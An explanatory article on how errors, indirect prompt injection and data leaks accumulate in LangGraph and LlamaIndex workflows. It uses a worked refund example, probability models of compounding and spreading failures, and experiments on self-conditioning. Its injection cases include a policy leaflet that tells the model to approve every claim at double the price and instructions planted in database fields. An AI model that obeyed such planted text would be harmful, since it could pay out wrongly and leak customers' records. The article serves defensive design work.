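# How risk accumulates in multi-step language-model workflows built from graphs and retrieval pipelines

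## Graph workflows, retrieval pipelines and the places where a check can sit

Many applications need more than one call to a language model. A program that handles refund claims, for example, has to work out what the customer wants, look up the shop's rules, find the order, write a decision and send it. Developers commonly build such a program as a series of steps, some calling a language model and others running ordinary code. Each step uses the output of earlier steps, so a mistake, a hostile instruction or a private record that enters at one step can reach every step after it.

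The simplest way to join the steps is a reasoning loop, in which the model reads everything so far, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Hu (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, a position paper without experiments, counted this pattern in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects. In such a loop, the rule that the policy lookup comes before the decision exists only as text, which the model may not follow. A graph workflow puts the rule into the program. Its steps are nodes, its permitted transitions are edges, and no node runs unless an edge leads to it. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of the field, describe a shift in practice towards explicit transitions, saved state and human approvals, with models left to make local decisions. The two designs can be combined, since a node can contain a reasoning loop.

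Most of the vocabulary comes from two open-source frameworks. LangGraph, from the company LangChain, arranges steps into graphs, and LlamaIndex connects models to documents and databases. An application can use both.

### A refund request in LangGraph

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a kettle from order 4471, bought for £60 five weeks ago, no longer heats, and asks for the money back. The shop's workflow has six nodes:

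1. Read: a model turns the email into a short record of the order number, the complaint and the customer's wish.
2. Retrieve: the program fetches passages from the shop's refund policy.
3. Query: a model writes a database query for the order and the customer's details, and the program runs it.
4. Draft: a model writes a decision and a reply.
5. Review: a separate model call compares the draft with the passages and the order, and accepts it or returns it for redrafting.
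6. Send: the program pays the refund and emails the reply.

The policy allows 30 days for unwanted goods and twelve months for faulty ones, so the right outcome is a refund of £60.

Nodes pass data to one another through the shared state, a record that LangChain describes as a snapshot of the application. Its named slots for the refund might be the request, the passages, the order, the draft and a list of messages. A node returns only the slots it changes, and each slot has a rule (a "reducer") for merging the new value with the old. By default the new value replaces the old one, so a second draft replaces the first. A developer can instead choose a rule that appends, as is usual for messages, and then every later model call that reads the list reads both drafts. A false statement in an appending slot therefore stays there even after a later node has corrected it. Returning an empty value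 does not clear the slot; the developer has to request an overwrite explicitly.

Access to the state is broad unless someone restricts it. A node can write to slots outside its declared input, and slots that the developer excludes from the graph's final output still appear by default when the application streams intermediate results. LangGraph also lets the program pass a node resources such as a database connection through what LangChain calls runtime context, without placing them in the shared state.

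Fixed edges lead from read to retrieve, then to query, and so on to review. The edge after review is conditional. LangGraph calls a routing function on the current state, and the function returns the name of the next node, here draft or send. Hu says the model's output determines this routing at run time. That is true of the refund workflow insofar as the reviewer's verdict picks the route, but the routing function is ordinary code, and a developer can have it count drafts and pass the case to a person after the third. LangGraph's own default limit is too high to rely on for this. Since version 1.1.4 it has allowed 10,007 "super-steps" per run (rounds of execution, each with one node or several parallel ones), enough for about 5,000 rounds of drafting and review.

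After each round, LangGraph can save a checkpoint, a copy of the shared state from which someone can later resume or inspect the run. In LangChain's example, a graph of two nodes in sequence produces four checkpoints: an empty one at the start, one with the user's input and one after each node. Counted the same way, the refund run produces eight checkpoints, or ten if the reviewer returns the draft once. Once the query node has put the customer's details into the state, they appear in six of those ten unless a node overwrites the slot. An alternative setting saves only when the run ends or pauses, but everything is lost if the process crashes midway.

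When a developer edits the state to correct an error, LangGraph writes a new checkpoint and leaves the old one unchanged. Checkpoints belong to a thread, such as one customer's conversation, and new input does not clear the thread, so a second email in that conversation starts from the state the first run left. For facts that should outlast a conversation, LangChain provides a separate store that all threads can share, so a false note about a customer can affect other conversations too. Arcjet's *LangGraph security guide*, from a firm that sells checks for such applications, warns that a bad turn can persist in saved state. Private data can also leak from the saved state.

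The shop may want a person to approve larger refunds, which a developer can arrange by having a node call a function named `interrupt`. LangChain explains that LangGraph then saves the state and waits indefinitely until someone resumes the run with a value such as true for approve or false for reject. The approver sees only what the developer chose to pass to that function, so an approver shown only the draft cannot notice a doctored policy passage. When the run resumes, the node starts again from its first line. A send node that issued the refund before calling `interrupt` would therefore pay before approval and might pay again after it. LangChain advises developers to place such effects after the pause and to re-read prices or policies that may have changed during a long wait. If someone can withdraw permission in the meantime, and the withdrawal has to take effect at once, the check belongs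 at the point where the program commits the payment.

### Passages and query engines in LlamaIndex

The retrieve node depends on work the shop did earlier. LlamaIndex's *Introduction to RAG* lists five stages of retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a model fetched text along with the question: loading, indexing, storing, querying and evaluation. The shop loads its policy documents, splits them into pieces and computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, for each piece. When a question about a faulty kettle arrives, the program computes an embedding for the question and returns the pieces whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

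LlamaIndex's *Documents / Nodes* uses "Node" for a chunk of a source document, whereas in LangGraph a node is a step of the workflow. Below, "node" always means a step, and "passage" means a piece of a document that a retriever returns. By default, each chunk in LlamaIndex inherits its document's metadata, such as the file name, so later code can tell where a passage came from.

LlamaIndex's *Querying* divides the last part of the pipeline into retrieval, postprocessing and response synthesis. In its example, the retriever fetches the ten closest passages, one postprocessor drops those with a similarity score below 0.7, and another keeps or rejects passages by keyword. Both postprocessors filter for relevance. A similarity score measures how close a passage is to the question, so a passage with a false rule or a planted instruction can still score high. Postprocessing is also a natural place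 to check content, since it runs after retrieval and before any model has read the text.

Response synthesis can involve several model calls or none. One mode drafts an answer from the first passage, then refines it with a separate model call for each further passage, so a false statement in an early passage can affect the text that later calls refine. Another mode retrieves the passages and returns them without sending them to a model. The refund workflow uses this second mode, so the draft node is the first model call to receive the policy.

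A query engine packages such a sequence into one component. LlamaIndex defines it as a component that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer along with the context that the model received. Developers can combine several engines into a larger one, according to LlamaIndex's *Query Engine*. The refund workflow's third node uses an engine for databases. LlamaIndex's *Text-to-SQL Guide (Query Engine + Retriever)* demonstrates one on a table of six cities. A model receives the table's structure and the question of which city has the highest population, then writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. The program runs the query, and a model turns the result into a sentence about Tokyo. The raw result, a single row with the name and the figure 13,960,000, stays available beside the sentence, so other code can compare the two. The guide warns that running arbitrary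 SQL is a security risk and recommends restricted roles, read-only databases or sandboxing. LlamaIndex's *Structured Data* repeats the warning.

### An error, an injection and a leak

An honest error is a wrong statement or action that nobody intended. It can enter the refund workflow at any node where a model writes something. The read node might record the complaint as "no longer wanted" instead of "no longer heats", and the 30-day rule would then apply. In a subtler case from the text-to-SQL guide, a model asked how many cities are in the US may write a query for rows labelled "US" when the table has "United States". The database runs the query without reporting an error and returns nothing, so the next model call gets no sign of the mistake. In the shop, a search for "faulty" in a column that has "defective" would fail in the same way. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that a model's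 fabrications turn into concrete failures once the model can act, and in this workflow the send node acts. Each further node increases the chance of an error somewhere in the workflow.

Indirect prompt injection needs an adversary. Someone places instructions in data that a model will later read, such as a web page, a document or a tool's output, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. In the refund workflow the obvious entrance is the retrieve node: a supplier's leaflet in the policy collection might contain a line telling the reader to approve every claim at double the price. The query node offers another, because customers fill in some database fields themselves, and a delivery note from last spring can carry an instruction into today's draft. (A customer who puts the instruction straight into the email is attempting direct injection, which enters at the read node.)

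Sensitive context is personal, confidential or secret data that would cause harm if it reached people not entitled to it. Such data, including the customer's address and payment details, enters mostly at the query node. It leaks when the draft quotes another customer's record, when the email goes to the wrong address, or when a log or checkpoint keeps the details where too many people can read them. The cause can be an honest error, such as a query that omits the customer number and returns everybody's orders, or an injected instruction to copy the record into the reply. Data may also leak without either if the developer passed along more than the task required.

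### Six positions for a check

The refund workflow has six kinds of place where code can stop and inspect what is passing.

| Position | Place in the refund workflow | What a check can inspect there |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Before the read node | The customer's email |
| Passages | Between retrieval and drafting | Text, similarity score and source file of each passage |
| Generated query and its result | Inside the query node, before and after the database runs the query | Tables, columns and filters; then the rows that come back |
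| Messages between nodes | On any edge, for instance from draft to review | The update that one node has written for the next |
| Tool call | Inside the send node, before the payment | Amount, recipient and other arguments |
| Final output | Before the reply leaves the shop | The complete text for the customer |

A check on user input can run in the application before it starts the graph, or in the graph's first node, as Arcjet's *How do I secure a LangGraph JS agent?* recommends. This check misses the supplier's leaflet and the delivery note, because the leaflet is still in the index and the note is still in the database when it runs. Data that enters midway through the graph needs a later check.

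The generated query is hard to check before it runs because LlamaIndex's packaged engine writes and runs it in one call. A check in the next node comes too late, so the developer has to modify the engine or put the check at the database connection. Checks on messages and tool calls are easier to add from outside. NVIDIA's *LangGraph Integration* describes how to wrap LangGraph nodes in the company's NeMo Guardrails library to check both the tool call and its result.

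Arcjet's *Agent guards for LangGraph* gives an example similar to the shop's, in which a model can use one tool to read a client's record, including personal data, and another to send email. Before the email provider runs, a check on the email tool examines the recipient and message body that the model chose. The check is meant to keep the record's sensitive fields from leaving the application, while still allowing the model to read them. The refund workflow also sends its reply by email, so one piece of code at this point could check both the tool call and the final output.

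### Instructions in the prompt and checks outside it

Instead of placing a check at any of these positions, the shop could write its protections into the draft node's prompt, telling the model never to refund more than the purchase price, to ignore instructions that appear inside policy passages, and never to mention another customer. A defence that relies only on such instructions is a prompt-only defence. An external check is code or a separate model that inspects data outside the working model and can block it, alter it or send it back. The two mechanisms differ in three ways, but these differences don't establish how well either one works.

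One difference between protections is whether they share a context with the text they guard against. In the draft node, the sentence "ignore instructions inside passages" and the leaflet's instruction to pay double are part of the same model input, and the output depends on both. Code that compares the refund with the price of the order takes two numbers and does not interpret the leaflet. A separate model that screens passages falls between these two cases. It has its own instructions and does not share the working model's context, but it still has to read the hostile text to judge it.

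Protections also differ in whether they can enforce a refusal. An instruction in a prompt only changes how likely each output is. If the model writes "refund £120" anyway, nothing in the prompt stops the send node from paying, but an external check can. Database permissions work this way. An older reference page from LangChain calls narrow permissions the best guard against a model that someone has prompted into deleting or altering data, because the database then rejects the command whoever wrote it. However, a check refuses only what its rule covers. HeimdaLLM's *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL*, from an open-source project for checking such queries, notes that a read-only account can still read all the data.

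Whether a check stops an action also depends on how it is wired into the workflow. LangChain warns that when a node chooses its successor by command, any fixed edge from that node still runs. If a check redirected a bad draft to a refusal node but a fixed edge still led to the send node, both nodes would run and the workflow would send the money. Arcjet says that a direct call to its check "fails open", so the action goes ahead if the check breaks down, unless the developer tests for that case.

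Prompt instructions and external checks also differ in the data they can use. Instructions in a prompt can draw only on what is in the model's context, which in the draft node includes the complaint, the passages, the order and the earlier messages. An external check can use data the developer has kept out of the prompt, for example by comparing the order's owner with the identity from the customer's login. But an external check may also have less data than the model. Code on the email tool that receives only a recipient and a message body can spot a card number, but it cannot tell whether the kettle was faulty.

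A second model call, such as the one in the review node, counts as an external check only if the routing function acts on its verdict, so that a rejected draft cannot reach the send node. If the developer just adds "check your answer before replying" to the drafting prompt, the defence is still prompt-only. A pause for human approval can also hold the run, with a person supplying the verdict.

Checks can be compared by their miss rate, the share of bad items they let through, and their false-alarm rate, the share of good items they stop. A check that passes 5 of 100 tampered passages and blocks 20 of 1,000 sound ones has a miss rate of 5 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. Neither rate measures whether the workflow finished its job. A check that blocked every passage would have a miss rate of zero, but the customer with the broken kettle would never get an answer. A third measure,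 safe completion, covers runs that end in a usable result free of the planted error or instruction.

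## Probability models of accumulating risk

Suppose that each step of the refund workflow goes wrong in 2 per cent of its executions. This rate and the others below for the refund workflow are illustrative. Measured rates appear with the name of the work that reports them.

### Independent steps

With a failure risk of p = 2 per cent, a step succeeds with probability 0.98. If the steps are independent, so that a failure at one neither raises nor lowers the risk at another, two steps both succeed with probability 0.98 × 0.98, and n steps all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Every other run contains at least one failure, so:

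chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For six nodes that each run once, this gives an 11.4 per cent chance of at least one failure. Loops raise that chance by adding executions. A claim that goes through thirteen rounds of drafting and review takes thirty step executions, twenty-six in those rounds and one each for reading, retrieval, the query and sending. The chance of at least one failure is then 45.5 per cent. Adding up the thirty risks of 2 per cent would give 60 per cent, which is too high because the sum counts a run with two failures twice.

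If the steps have different risks, then by the same reasoning the overall success probability is the product of their separate success probabilities. When every step has the same small risk p, (1 − p)^n is approximately e^(−pn), and *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that it never exceeds that value. For thirty executions at 2 per cent risk each, the approximation gives 54.9 per cent and the exact figure is 54.5. Overall risk therefore depends roughly on the product of p and n, so a workflow with half the risk per step can run for about twice as many steps at the same overall risk.

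*GraphFlow* (2026), which describes a graph-based system for clinical workflows, reports that 97.08 per cent of calls at its workflows' boundaries succeeded. At these boundaries, an outage or a missing authorisation can stop a run. If each call's outcome were independent, the chance that every call succeeds would be about 86 per cent for five calls and 74 per cent for ten. *GraphFlow* presents these figures as illustrations, since one outage can affect several calls and a retry or a member of staff can resolve a failure.

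The number of steps is not fixed either. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into one of eighty. A refund claim that takes thirty executions because the reviewer kept rejecting the drafts is probably harder than one that takes six, so a p estimated from short runs would understate the risk in long ones.

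### The length of task a workflow can finish

The formula also gives the longest task that a workflow can complete at a chosen success rate. Write a for step accuracy (1 − p) and s for the success rate. Setting a^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives n × ln a = ln s, and therefore:

n = ln s / ln a

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this under two assumptions, that step accuracy is constant and independent and that the model never corrects itself. They use it for intuition and go on to measure how far models depart from it. Rounded down to whole steps, the formula gives these lengths:

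| Step accuracy | 50% success | 80% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
| 98% | 34 steps | 11 steps | 5 steps |
| 99% | 68 steps | 22 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 223 steps | 105 steps |

Raising step accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent lets a workflow run 34 more steps with at least a 50 per cent chance of success, whereas raising it from 90 to 91 per cent adds less than one step. Sinha and colleagues conclude that small gains in step accuracy can matter much more than they appear to. Small losses can matter as much. If a new model version lowers step accuracy from 99 to 98 per cent, a workflow that could run for 68 steps at the same chance of success can now run for only 34.

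The ratio between columns barely depends on accuracy. A task that succeeds 80 per cent of the time is about a third as long as one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. Ord (2025) applied this reasoning to tasks measured by how long they take a human in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, and called the task length at which an agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time its half-life.

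### Steps that fail together or apart

Real steps are rarely independent, so their individual success rates don't determine how often the agent succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs both of two steps to succeed, when each succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the agent succeeds a quarter of the time. If a single coin toss decides both, the agent succeeds half the time when both steps succeed on heads, and never when one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

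The failure rates of the individual steps limit the chance that at least one step fails in a run. That chance is at least the largest single-step rate, because every run in which that step fails is a failed run. It is at most the sum of all the rates, because the sum counts each failed run at least once.

| Step executions at 2% each | Largest single risk | Independent steps | Sum of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
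| Six | 2% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Thirty | 2% | 45.5% | 60% |

For a short workflow, the overall risk calculated by assuming independent steps is already close to the maximum. If each step's risk stays at 2 per cent, dependence between six steps can raise the overall risk only slightly, though it could lower it a lot.

The true figure moves towards the lower limit when the same runs fail at many steps. A confusing email can lead the read node to record the wrong complaint, so the program fetches the wrong passages and the model drafts the wrong decision. In the extreme case, two customers in a hundred write emails that cause every step to fail, and no other run has a failure.

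The risk that a run fails approaches the sum of the risks at each step when the steps fail on different claims. Odd phrasing might cause an error in the read node, a rarely used policy in the retriever, and a misspelt product name in the query. In the extreme case, no run fails twice, so each of the thirty executions causes a different two runs in every hundred to fail. Only 42 of the hundred are still clean before the thirtieth execution, so the risk to a clean run has risen from 2 to 4.8 per cent.

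When claims vary in difficulty, fewer runs fail than the independence formula predicts from the average risk. Suppose half of all claims are simple, with a risk of 0.5 per cent per step, and half are hard, with a risk of 5 per cent. The average risk is 2.75 per cent, so the formula predicts that 56.7 per cent of thirty-step runs will fail. Only 46.2 per cent do, because the failures are concentrated among the hard claims. Each claim's risk stays the same, but the average risk per step among runs that are still clean falls from 2.75 to about 1.4 per cent by the end, because most of the hard claims have already failed.

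That effect makes real data harder to interpret. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the half-life hypothesis and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that the evidence is a curve of success against task length, which mixes easy and hard tasks. Zhao proves that a constant, falling or rising risk within each task can produce the same curve, at least for the kind of gently sloping curves that analysts have fitted. Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish these possibilities because they show how much tasks differ, but using them requires further assumptions, such as that runs of the same task are independent. So if a team's logs show success levelling off in long runs, that alone does not establish that later steps are safer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang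 and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

Correlation between step failures is easily confused with a rise in the risk of each step. If the step risks are fixed, positive correlation cannot make failure of the whole task exponentially more likely than it would be if the failures were independent, although *Beyond pass@1* (2026) asserts that it does. The chance that the task fails is at most the sum of the step risks, which grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and a probability cannot keep growing exponentially without passing 100 per cent. Long tasks can still do worse than the independence formula predicts if the step risks rise, for instance because the context grows longer or fills with the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues measured both effects.

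The product formula holds even when steps are not independent, provided each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. Longer contexts can lower these probabilities. A tendency to make more mistakes after the first one does not change them, because they apply only to runs with no mistakes so far, but it does affect whether a run can recover.

### Errors, injections and leaks

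The probability of at least one failure overstates the risk from accidental errors, because a later step may correct them. The review node might notice that the customer wrote "no longer heats" and return the draft. If each step introduces an error into a clean run with probability 2 per cent, and each later step repairs an existing error with probability 20 per cent, then over thirty executions 45.5 per cent of runs contain an error at some point, but only about 9 per cent end with one. The share of runs containing an error levels off as steps are added, at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20), where new errors balance repairs.

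Repair helps much less against an injected instruction, which may need to work only once. If the draft node follows the instruction in the supplier's leaflet and the send node pays £120, a correct draft one round later does not undo the payment. Repeated exposure can also raise the risk. If thirteen drafting calls each read the leaflet and each have an independent 2 per cent chance of following the instruction, the chance that at least one does so is 23 per cent. If the model reacts to the same text in much the same way each time, the overall chance stays near 2 per cent. Unlike accidental errors, attacks can be aimed at the weakest entry point and repeated. At 1 per cent success per attempt, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so an average over ordinary runs is a poor guide to risk under attack.

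A leak has no repair rate, because restoring an earlier checkpoint does not recall a sent email. Wang and colleagues define an unauthorised disclosure as a safety failure whatever the final answer, whereas a malformed call can be a recovered error. The relevant figure is therefore the probability of at least one leak during the run, which remains 45.5 per cent even if every customer receives a perfect reply. The number of leaks also matters, since each may expose another person's record. Thirty executions at 2 per cent produce an average of 0.6 leaks per run, whether or not the steps are independent.

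### How a false claim spreads

The calculation so far assumes that failures are independent, but one false claim in the shared state can cause others. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checks on the handoffs between agents, treats the independence calculation only as intuition because a defect can grow as later agents reuse earlier output.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this growth with mathematics borrowed from the study of contagion. They follow a single false claim, such as "the customer no longer wants the kettle", through a group of agents that exchange messages in rounds. Treat each agent as a node, and let xᵢ(t) be the probability that node i relies on the claim in round t. The model needs three more quantities:

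- The adjacency matrix A is a table of zeros and ones that records who reads whom. Its entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if node i reads the output of node j, and 0 otherwise.
- The adoption probability β is the chance that a node takes up the claim in one round from one source that relies on it.
- The recovery rate δ is the chance that a node which relies on the claim drops it in a round, through self-correction, an outside check or simple forgetting.

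The update from one round to the next is:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) xᵢ(t) + (1 − xᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t))]

The first term covers nodes that already rely on the claim and keep it. The second covers nodes that do not rely on it, and multiplies their share by the chance that they adopt it from at least one source. The bracket is the independence formula with sources in place of steps. If β is 0.5 and a node reads two sources that both rely on the claim, it adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 per cent. The model treats the two sources as separate chances of adoption even if both copied the claim from the same policy passage.

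When the claim is still rare, products of small probabilities hardly matter, and the update simplifies to multiplication by the matrix (1 − δ)I + βA, where I is the identity matrix. Whether repeated multiplication makes the probabilities grow or shrink depends on the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), which is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. Each round multiplies the dominant pattern by 1 − δ + βρ(A). That factor exceeds 1, and the claim spreads from a small start, when:

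βρ(A) > δ

This example uses β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, which are also invented. In a loop where each node reads only the one before it, such as the two-node loop of draft and review, the spectral radius is 1 whatever the loop's length. The factor is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the claim dies out. If each node starts with a 1 per cent chance of relying on it, that chance falls to about 0.35 per cent after ten rounds. In a group of five nodes that all read one another, the spectral radius is 4, one less than the number of nodes, and the factor is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The same 1 per cent grows to 5.6 per cent in ten rounds and eventually levels off at about 46 per cent. The individual nodes behave the same way in both cases. With these rates, a fully connected group of three is exactly at the threshold.

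The condition βρ(A) > δ fails as a test of safety in a graph without cycles, because the spectral radius describes growth over many rounds and a refund can go wrong in a single pass. Without its redrafting edge, the refund workflow is a sequence in which no node reads a later node's output. The powers of A count the routes of each length through the graph. In a graph without cycles, no route is longer than the longest path, so a high enough power of A is zero. The spectral radius is therefore also zero, and the condition can never hold. Yet if each of six nodes runs once and passes the claim on with probability 0.9, the claim travels all five edges with probability 0.9^5, or 59 per cent.

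Xie and colleagues' own experiment includes such a case, in which they planted a codeword in a one-way chain of five agents. By the last round, it had reached an average of 92 per cent of the agents. They call the threshold a theoretical heuristic and warn against treating it as a calibrated predictor of risk. The threshold also treats β and δ as constants, although agents may adopt an official-sounding claim more readily, and abandon it less readily, than a clumsily worded one.

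To use the model, a developer has to build A from what each node reads, which can differ from the transitions drawn in the graph. If a LangGraph thread keeps its messages from one email to the next, the read node in the second run may receive what the draft node wrote in the first. The workflow then has a cycle across the conversation, even if no single run contains one.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

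If an external check after every step of the thirty-step run catches 80 per cent of failures, and the program repairs every failure caught, the remaining risk is 0.4 per cent per step. The chance of at least one uncorrected failure in the run then falls from 45.5 to 11.3 per cent. False alarms accumulate by the same formula. A check that wrongly flags 1 per cent of good steps interrupts 1 − 0.99^30, or 26 per cent, of the thirty-step runs in which nothing was wrong. Because good steps are much more common than bad ones, 38 per cent of the check's alarms are false.

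What happens after an alarm matters as much as how often alarms occur. Suppose every alarm ends the run without repair. Of a hundred runs, about 40 then finish correctly, 5 finish with an unnoticed failure and the rest stop. Without the check, about 55 would finish correctly and 45 with a failure. The check prevents most of the damage but also reduces the number of correct completions. That trade-off may be worthwhile for payments but not for drafting replies that a person will read anyway.

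*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) extends the calculation to checks that trigger imperfect repairs. Let c be the share of failures that the check catches, r the share of those that the program then repairs, f the false-alarm rate, and b the share of false alarms that lead to a "correction" which spoils a good step. Step accuracy changes from a to:

a′ = a(1 − fb) + (1 − a)cr

Checking each step improves accuracy only if (1 − a)cr is greater than afb, where a is the accuracy of a step without the check, c is the share of errors the check catches, r is the share of caught errors that are repaired, f is the false-alarm rate, and b is the chance that a false alarm makes a correct output wrong. With a = 98 per cent, c = 80 per cent, r = 90 per cent, f = 1 per cent and b = 50 per cent, accuracy rises to 98.95 per cent, and the success rate of thirty-step runs rises from 55 to 73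 per cent. If the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent instead, the success rate falls to 40 per cent. A check that often changes correct outputs can therefore introduce more errors than it fixes, and the more accurate the working model already is, the lower the false-alarm rate must be for the check to help.

A developer might add a second check to catch what the first one misses. If each check misses 20 per cent of failures and their misses are independent, both miss 4 per cent. But some failures are harder to spot than others. Suppose each check misses 80 per cent of the most plausible fifth of failures and 5 per cent of the rest, with independent misses within each group. Each check still misses 20 per cent overall, but both miss 13 per cent. If each execution independently has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one uncaught failure in thirty executions is then 7.5 per cent,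 compared with 2.4 per cent if the checks' misses were fully independent and 11.3 per cent with one check. If both checks miss exactly the same failures, the second catches nothing new and can only add false alarms.

The same problem affects schemes that ask several models and take a vote. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lyzr, calculates that a vote among five independent models with a 5 per cent error rate each would be wrong only 0.12 per cent of the time, and reports 3.4 errors per million with up to thirteen voters. Its formula for correlated errors assumes that all voters share one outcome in some fraction of cases and vote independently in the rest. The paper puts that fraction, the correlation, at about 0.08 for models from different families. Shared errors alone would then occur in 0.4 per cent of cases (8 per cent of 5 per cent),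 or 4,000 per million, and adding voters would not reduce them. The formula also does not support the paper's conclusion that voting would tolerate a correlation of 0.99. For thirteen voters to meet a target of 3.4 errors per million, the correlation could be at most about 0.00005.

Checks tend to fail together when they rely on the same evidence. If the policy passages include a false rule from a supplier's leaflet, a review node that compares the draft with those passages will probably approve a draft that follows the rule. A second reviewer with the same passages will probably approve it too, even if it is built on a different model. Code that compares the refund with the order's price does not have this weakness, because it never uses the passages.

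## Experiments on errors that arise without an attacker

The independence formula assumes that every step carries the same risk and that failures are unrelated. Researchers can test these assumptions by giving a model a long task made of equal steps and recording where it goes wrong. Changing one condition while holding the rest fixed helps them find causes. The measured failure rates are a poor guide to other applications, though, because a workflow like the refund example has unequal steps and takes its inputs from customers.

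### A long task made of easy steps

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that separates carrying out a plan from making one. The model receives a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Because the model is given the plan in the words and the knowledge in the dictionary, a wrong total comes from faulty execution. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model makes a given update correctly, even if the total it started from was wrong.

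The main test covered seven open-weight models, four from the Qwen3 family and three from Gemma3, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent on each turn would do so in 86 per cent of runs.

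Accuracy fell as the runs went on, and Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. A longer context might make each turn harder whatever it contains, or the model's own mistakes in the context might lead to further mistakes. To separate the two, they replaced the model's past answers with their own, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no mistakes, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length alone explains part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

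Larger models were more accurate over long runs but were no better at withstanding their own earlier mistakes. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy also fell as errors in the history increased. This effect, called self-conditioning, matters only after a run's first mistake, when it makes recovery harder.

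The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training rewards success at the task over a likely continuation of the text, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns weakens the influence of those turns. The models' written reasoning did not refer to their previous answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

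### Attempts at self-correction

Sinha and colleagues tested self-checking as a prompt-only defence. They instructed models to verify the previous total in each turn, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. Gemma3 models improved in the early turns, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check itself.

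Deleting old turns worked better. Gemma3-12B was more accurate when its context held only the most recent turns, and shorter windows did better than longer ones. The method suits this task because the latest total contains all the information needed. In the refund workflow, a developer could similarly have each new draft replace the last one in the shared state instead of appending it to a list. The draft node would still need to receive the reviewer's reason for rejecting the old draft, and the experiment does not test whether rejected drafts do the same harm as wrong totals.

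Taking a majority vote among several answers in each turn helped only slightly. Dividing the work more finely did not consistently help either, so splitting a job into more nodes is not safer in itself. With the total number of additions held fixed, Qwen3-32B did poorly when it had many turns with few additions in each, while Gemma3-12B did worst with medium-sized turns.

Reasoning greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the non-reasoning models they tested got beyond six words. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If the independence formula held, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one mistake in 9,750 steps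 and Claude's to one in 1,900.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Sinha and colleagues present their findings as observations about current models, which further training might change. Adding numbers is also a narrow task, so they looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests, searching for runs that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimated that such runs made up roughly 20 per cent of failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 per cent in WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiment because nobody varied the history and a person had to judge which failures fitted the description.

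### Chains in which models revise one another

A run can also recover if a later model corrects what an earlier one wrote. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models write about ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model after the first received the original question and all the earlier answers. The experiment used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, with 250 runs at each chain length.

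To score an answer, the researchers' program splits it into single factual claims. It compares the embedding of each claim with those of verified facts, and a separate model classifies the claim as correct, unsupported, invented or contradictory. The program combines the two results and averages them over the claims to get a hallucination score between 0 and 1. The amplification factor is the last model's score divided by the first model's, so a value below 1 means the chain reduced the score.

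| Chain | First score | Last score | Amplification factor | Factual accuracy, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.837 | 0.795 to 0.790 |
| Three models | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.645 | 0.789 to 0.769 |

The chains reduced hallucination by this measure, but factual accuracy also fell slightly. Jamshidi and colleagues tracked individual claims from one answer to the next, which helps explain why. They classify 54.6 per cent of the transitions as corrections or weakenings and 7.3 per cent as amplifications. In another 15.2 per cent, the next model deleted the claim or "corrected" something that had been right, so some of the reduction in hallucination came from saying less.

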